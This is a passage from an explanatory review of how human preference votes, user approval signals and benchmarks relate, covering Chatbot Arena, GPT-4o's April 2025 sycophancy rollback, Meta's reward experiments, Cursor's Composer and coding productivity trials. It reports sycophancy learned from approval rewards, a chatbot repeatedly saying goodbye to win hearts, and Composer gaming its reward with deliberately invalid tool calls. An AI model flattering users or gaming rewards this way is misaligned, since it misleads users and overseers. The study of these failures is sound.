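GPT-4o-mini fell further when LMSYS corrected only for formatting than when it corrected only for length, even though length matters more overall. This may be partly because formatted answers also tend to be longer. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

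LMSYS notes that the correction is based on observational data, not an experiment, so like AlpacaEval's correction, it may treat useful text, such as step-by-step working, as style. The effects can also depend on the task. Arena found a different pattern for answers based on web searches, and in August 2025 it went back to showing uncorrected ratings for those by default.

### Correlations across models

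In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared human preferences with benchmark scores for Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a scale of 1 to 7. They then correlated the average ratings in 55 categories with scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

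Most of the correlations were strongly positive. HellaSwag, several MMLU subjects, and tests of reading and common sense were among the best predictors of human ratings. But ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit harmful or dishonest answers mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open-ended questions had little relation to most benchmarks.

Although this study includes many people and benchmarks, each correlation has only four data points, one per model. A correlation from so few points must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The models also differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve steadily with size will correlate.

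Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, and they interpret these as general ability plus subtler factors such as safety. But three is the maximum possible with four models, because four scores can differ from their average in only three independent ways. They also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, though the researchers warn against reading much into so small a sample.

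*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used far more models but no human votes. The study took results for 4,576 open models on six benchmarks and kept the 4,364 models with complete data. To get preferences, it used reward models to score each model's answers to the IFEval prompts. It excluded IFEval from the benchmarks used for prediction, leaving 21,065 questions.

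The BenchAlign method gives every question a weight and scores a model by adding up the weights of the questions it answers correctly. It learns the weights with the same kind of loss as a reward model, but compares two models instead of two answers. A question's weight goes up if the models that answer it correctly tend to rank higher in preference.

The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table shows rank correlations with the helpfulness ranking from ArmoRM, a reward model.

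| Size of models tested | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 13B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Over 30B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Over 70B | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

A plain benchmark average therefore predicted this ranking poorly, although the questions contained much of the information needed to predict it. The result depends on the reward model. With another one, based on GPT-2, the correlation for the largest models was 0.04 before reweighting and only 0.33 after. BenchAlign also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. In hindsight, 20 well-chosen models would often have been enough, but the researchers found no way to pick them in advance.

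Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may miss much of the variety in what people want. The length experiments showed that reward models can also favour longer or more elaborate answers, so some of the reweighted questions may predict a model's style.

### Why the leaders can be different

A strong correlation across all models can disappear among the best ones. Suppose a benchmark score and a vote rating both equal a model's general ability plus a separate random part. Their correlation is then

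$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the spread in ability and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of each random part. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and the random parts have one of 3, the correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. If ability varies by only 1 point among the leaders, it is 1/10, or 0.10. Votes and benchmarks are just as accurate as before, but the leaders are so close in ability that tone, formatting and luck decide their order.

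Gutierrez and colleagues' figures don't show clearly whether this happens in practice. The plain correlation was lower for models over 70B parameters than for models over 30B, but the margins of error are wide, and the correlation for models over 13B falls between the two.

Even a perfect correlation across models would not show how training on votes changes one model's benchmark scores. Measuring that requires scores from before and after the training. Meta put all four Llama 2 models through similar training, and the larger ones did better in both human comparisons and benchmarks because they were larger. If Meta had then trained the 7B model to win more comparisons, its benchmark scores could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. In the length experiments, a reward for length alone raised win rates about as much as a reward model did, but there is no reason to expect it to improve a model's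 mathematics.

### What a known sample of people preferred

Arena's voters choose to visit the site, and many are software developers. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, runs a similar project with people sampled from the general population of the UK and the US. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, up to June 2026. Each person talks to two unnamed models about a topic that matters to them. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner.

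The four dimensions overlap a lot. One factor explains 65% of the variation in the five ratings, probably because people form a single impression and apply it to every rating. In about 42% of votes, all the dimensions favoured the overall winner, with at most one tie. In another 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one favoured the loser. Trust ratings favoured the loser most often in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

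Prolific reports that reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half overall. People found the models careful and clinical and preferred livelier ones.

How much groups of people differ depends on the measure. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity explain about 1% of how people judge. The detailed result behind that figure is about how much people write in their optional comments, although these traits were also almost unrelated to which of the three voting patterns a person showed. Small differences still add up over thousands of votes. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's top Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

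Prolific also had a language model score the conversations, and compared how three features affected votes. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The second column adjusts for how strong each model is overall.

| One standard deviation more of | All votes pooled | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

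Between equally strong models, the more sycophantic answer should win about 53% of the time and the more effective one about 56%. Longer answers did slightly worse, unlike in LMSYS's 2024 data. The voters, models and conversations were all different, so the difference doesn't show that people's preferences about length have changed.

The gap between the two columns illustrates the problem with correlations across models. More than half of the apparent reward for sycophancy came from differences between models. Prolific attributes this to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but such models would lower the pooled figure. The pooled figure is higher than the adjusted one, so the stronger models must have scored as more sycophantic on average. A reward model trained on these votes without the adjustment could still learn to overvalue sycophancy.

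Style may influence votes more as models become more alike. The share of votes that Prolific attributes to surface features such as flattery or length rose from 6.6% to nearly 9% between mid-2025 and 2026.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, and its Maverick model immediately ranked second on the Arena. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

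The Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the requests, answers and votes. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to tighten their rules. They also added the released version to the site, where it entered in 32nd place.

Two versions of one model ended up 30 places apart. This is better evidence about training than a correlation between unrelated models, because the two versions presumably shared most of their knowledge and skills. It suggests that post-training for conversation can win many votes without a comparable gain in ability. But Meta didn't release the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't check this by running capability benchmarks on it. A 30-place gap also doesn't mean a huge difference in win rate, since many models in the middle of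 the table have similar ratings.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta had tried. Singh and colleagues collected battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Developers could test such models under false names, see the ratings privately and publish only the rating they liked best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model less often than its competitors.

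Picking the best of several scores makes a model look better than it is. If a developer tests ten identical models, and the limited number of votes gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports entering the same 8B model twice and getting scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a 32B model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

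Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from the noise. Arena's better argument is that this benefit fades as the public model collects new votes, which dilute the lucky ones. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage then shrinks towards zero.

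The paper's larger estimate is weak. It comes from a simulation, and the paper reports the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. If ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

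New votes don't remove a real difference between versions. If voters prefer one of ten versions for its warmer tone, that version keeps its lead after release. Arena considers this good because the site has helped the developer find its best model. But the tests identify only the version that wins the most votes, and the developer may have passed over a more accurate one.

In its first public response, the Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison was disappointed and objected that this avoided the main issue, which is that developers who can hide their other results have an incentive to keep submitting versions until one scores well.

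### Training on Arena conversations

Private tests also give developers data, because they can keep the requests that the site sends to their own servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models account for 40.9% of the total, which is close to the paper's combined figure of 38.6% for the two groups of open models.

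Old requests are useful for training because users send some of them again. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received, about 20% of the requests were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much this data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7B Cohere base model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest was Cohere's own mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers on Arena Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

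| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains don't carry over to tasks outside the Arena. MMLU alone is weak evidence for this, because it mostly tests knowledge, and Ivison and colleagues had found that training on preference datasets barely changes a model's factual knowledge. Mathematics and coding scores would have been more informative. Singh and colleagues also trained each model only once, so a difference of a point or two on MMLU may be noise.

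The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned to imitate answers from Arena battles, not to produce the answers that voters preferred. It therefore measures the value of the site's conversations more than the value of its votes. Ivison and colleagues came closer to testing the votes by running DPO on Arena comparisons, which improved instruction following but sharply reduced safety.

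Arena objected that Arena Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there isn't a gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that is again a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that a model trained on similar requests would gain as much with human voters as it does with GPT-4o as the judge.

### The Arena since the dispute

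LMArena adopted some of its critics' proposals but rejected the most important one. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Under its September 2025 policy, any developer may test several unreleased versions, and LMArena marks a model's score as preliminary until it has enough post-release votes. Results for unreleased models still go only to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing.

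Since May 2026, Arena's ratings have also included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison partway through. These chats involve longer and harder requests, but their votes brought two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both in its regression, as it does for style.

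By late October 2026, Arena had separate leaderboards for text, images, video, search, documents, coding and agents, and it was still adding new models every few days. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard in September. In July, the company launched AutoEvals, which ranks models without new votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals uses reward models built from millions of earlier votes. It could therefore share the weaknesses of other reward models, especially if developers start to train for it.

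Arena has partly moved away from asking people what they like when it evaluates agents. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, records what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or have to try again. One of these measures originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it can judge. In October, it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task, all of which a voter who sees only the final answer could easily miss.

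## GPT-4o in April 2025: user approval as a training signal

Arena's voters usually judge models on a site built for comparing them, whereas ChatGPT users can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down during their own conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, after training it partly on those ratings. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

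### The update and its rollback

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several rewards. These rewards measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Developers often test small changes separately and then combine them into one update.

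The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. OpenAI did not give the reward's formula or weight. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from 29 April, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of training, so the new element may have been how directly the presses affected the reward.

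The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the system prompt in response to the model's behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Good test results and a few doubts

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new model and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still had the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

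Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

A randomized A/B test is better evidence of a model's effect than a correlation across models, because the groups differ only in the model they use. But it only covers the outcomes the developer records. One of OpenAI's measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI had just used as a reward signal in training, so it had the same weakness as a win rate after preference training.

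People also usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone who is told that a flawed business plan is excellent may press thumbs-up and then lose money on the plan a year later. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change should capture some of users' later regret, but only if they connect the loss with the answer.

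OpenAI also changed its release process so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI was less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about what it had added to the update, which tests it had run and why it had launched. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

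To confirm this explanation, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without each change in turn and measure sycophancy each time. Neither account reports such an experiment, so the case shows that a model can have good benchmark results and user approval and still be seriously sycophantic, but not how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

### Why preference data can reward agreement

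Earlier research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworker judgements. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with

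$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the feature's effect. The largest effects moved the probability from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to an $\alpha_i$ of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest.

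Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. If agreement and truthfulness both have an $\alpha$ of 0.24, and one answer agrees with a false belief while the other corrects it, the effects cancel and crowdworkers choose each answer half the time. A reward model trained on these choices would learn both preferences, and a small change to the data or the rewards could make it favour either answer.

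Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and for truthful answers. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

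Those raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may well believe the false claim. The user also usually sees only one answer, with no correction to compare it with. Thumbs data could therefore reward agreement more strongly than crowdworkers' comparisons do.

Optimizing against such a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed.

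In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta object that agreement is often the right response. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were and whether the user's claims were valid. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the last column gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

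| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right, which counts against the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena's voters, who most resemble ChatGPT's users, clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. OpenAI had noticed that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where such claims are probably common.

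AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI-written grading rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played down those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

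### How two harmless changes can combine

A small example shows how OpenAI's suspected cause could work. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The main reward gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users would give a thumbs-up to 40% of the honest answers and 90% of the flattering ones. If the developer gives approval a weight of $w$ and the main reward the remaining $1-w$, the honest answer leads by

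$$(1-w)\times 0.2 - w\times 0.5$$

The last column assumes the two answers were equally likely before reinforcement learning and that $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of an honest answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The lead disappears when $w$ reaches about 0.29. Now suppose the developer sets $w$ to only 0.2, but a separate change halves the honest answer's lead in the main reward, from 0.2 to 0.1.

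| Version | Lead in main reward | Weight on approval | Total lead | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Approval reward only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 65% |
| Other change only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 73% |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 45% |

Most answers are still honest after either change alone, but most are flattering when the two are combined. An A/B test of the combined version would look excellent, because the share of answers that would get a thumbs-up rises from 46% to 67%. The developer would notice the problem only by measuring honesty directly, and could have seen honesty fall after each separate change.

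### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta tested a similar reward at different strengths. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. The researchers trained an 8B model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier chat models that had not been trained to win hearts, the 8B model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

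They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. People whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying. This is only a correlation. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70B Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

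| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness reward | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about 1 answer in 1,000 got a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% gain is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

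The paper's introduction says that hearts rose while helpfulness and safety held steady, but its results show that the helpfulness and safety rewards both fell. The helpfulness loss is hard to interpret as a percentage because reward scores have no natural zero.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Answer length barely changed, so a length correction would not have revealed the problem. Live approval still rose, most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

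### Engagement and benchmark scores in one report

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports both capability benchmarks and live user behaviour. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained raters who chose the more engaging answer. The table compares version 7, the last before the public launch, with Meta's baseline, Llama 3 70B. HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

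| Test | Llama 3 70B | CharacterFlywheel version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| IFEval | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 66.6 |

All six scores fell, most of all in harder mathematics and one of the programming tests. Meta's process combines SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and these scores don't show which stage caused the losses. Not every score fell steadily during development. IFEval rose from about 75 in version 2 to 84.8 in version 7.

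After the launch, Meta tested each new version against the previous one for seven days, and seven of the eight versions increased engagement. Version 14, for example, raised the average share of days on which people used the characters by 8.8% and the amount of use among active people by 11.2%. But the published benchmarks stop at version 7, so outsiders can't tell whether the later gains in engagement came with further losses in capability. The earlier live tests of versions 2 to 4 were too small to settle the question.

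Engagement is a closer measure of what people want from an entertainment product than from an assistant, but more use does not establish that someone benefited. Measuring engagement did, however, expose a failure that a reward model's scores had not revealed. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons, yet the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, with real users in place of the gold model. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%.

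Meta also decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose answers for SFT. Users tended to skip the button after a useful clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also pressed it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.

### Training on the edits that programmers keep

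Programmers give a different kind of feedback when they keep or delete a model's code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses such feedback to train its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy.

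In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, before each release but gives no comparable scores. Responses also became 10.3% faster, and the speed alone may have pleased users.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. But many of GPT-4o's real users approved of flattery. Whether users keep the code is probably a stricter signal than their approval, since flattery can't make a program run. But a programmer can keep an edit without noticing a fault in it. In the sales-report example, the corrected line would stay in the code whether or not the assistant had warned about the invoices.

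Composer also learned ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions because goodbyes earned more hearts. In both cases the reward changed how often the model asked questions, whether or not the user needed them.

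A well-designed reward can still train a model to hold back when users are unlikely to want its output. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Cursor trained its code-completion model, Tab, to show a suggestion only when the user was likely enough to accept it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion is then worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$).

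### Measuring sycophancy in newer models

Early tests mostly measured whether a model changed its answer to suit the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants questions and responded to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

A newer test, SycoDrift, distinguishes justified agreement from sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled. A language model grades whether the answer challenges a claim that needs correcting. Its grades matched human judgements on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

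The test covered 14 models and varied the information placed before the message. A matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with personal details also raised agreement, even when the details belonged to someone else, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. These results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although an invented profile is simpler than the information ChatGPT stores about a real person.

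SycoDrift measures one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a model gives in gradually over a long conversation. Prolific's sycophancy scores come from real conversations, which are closer to ordinary use, but the models did not all receive the same false claims.

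## Trials with programmers and patients: scores, liking and results

Sycophancy tests can show that a model agrees too readily, but not whether this leaves the user worse off. Studies of people at work can measure such effects. Most of these studies are of programmers, because programmers leave detailed records and researchers can test whether their code runs.

Few studies measure the same models' benchmark scores, how much users like them and what results users get with them. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured all three for seven models. Developers have long since replaced those models, but few later studies have matched the design.

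### Seven models and 17 tasks

The 243 participants, about 80% of them computing students, had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, some had a model that suggested code as they typed, and some had one that answered questions in a chat window. The models were two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, except for GPT-4o, which they added later. The models had no access to the task descriptions, so participants had to explain what they wanted, as people do at work.

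People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The table's time and helpfulness figures combine the typing and chat versions of each model. GPT-4o was available only in chat, which people generally rated as more helpful.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
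| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | – | – | 6.9 |

Only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed how many tasks people finished.

Benchmark scores predicted the direction of the gains better than their size. The 34B CodeLlama chat model scored 19% higher than the 7B model on HumanEval, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the 34B model, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were no faster than GPT-3.5's. Parts of each task, such as reading the instructions and explaining them to the model, take time however good the model is.

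How much the models helped also varied by type of task. With a model, people spent 26.3% less time on data manipulation and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithm problems, nearly all of which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but people may have gained least on the tasks most like the benchmark.

### Why acceptance rates can mislead

Companies can measure the acceptance rate, the share of a model's suggestions that users accept, from ordinary use without timing anyone. The 34B CodeLlama had the lowest acceptance rate in this study, although it saved its users about a minute per task. More than half of the people who commented on its autocomplete suggestions complained that it lacked context. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the 7B model or GPT-3.5. The delay annoyed people but didn't significantly slow their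 work.

An acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much time each suggestion saves. Suppose a programmer spends 2 seconds reading each of 100 suggestions, or 200 seconds in total. With one model, she accepts 15 suggestions that save 10 seconds each, so she loses 50 seconds overall. With another, she accepts only 5, but each saves a minute, so she gains 100 seconds overall.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the 34B CodeLlama stayed in the code more often than those from the 7B model, which is consistent with the time savings. Cursor's reward for edits that users keep uses a similar signal.

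The paper concludes that preferences do not correlate with performance, but the evidence is weak. GPT-3.5 had both the highest acceptance rate and the largest time saving. The mismatch comes from the 34B CodeLlama, whose acceptance rate was not significantly different from the 7B model's ($p = 0.19$). The differences in copying were not significant either. The study is therefore good evidence that preferences can be a poor guide to performance, but it does not show that they usually are.

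Some chat users wanted shorter answers, and one asked the assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only". Judges in the length experiments had often favoured longer answers but, unlike the chat users, they had no task to finish.

Nor can the study isolate the effect of preference training, because its models differ in size, maker and pretraining.

### Experienced developers who felt faster

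Students solving short exercises may gain more from a model than experts working on code they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such experts. The researchers, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

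The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, 246 in all. For each job, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated the effect as

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

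Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed. AI may have led them to do more than the job required, but the evidence that extra work caused the slowdown is mixed.

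Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why they felt faster or kept using it. Their belief that they were faster is a form of liking, and the trial compared it with a measured result. The trial did not compare models with different benchmark scores, so it can't directly show whether a higher-scoring model helps people more.

The slowdown applies to a narrow setting, in which the developers already knew their code well and their projects had strict standards that a model could easily miss. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

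### Measuring the gain when nobody wants to work without AI

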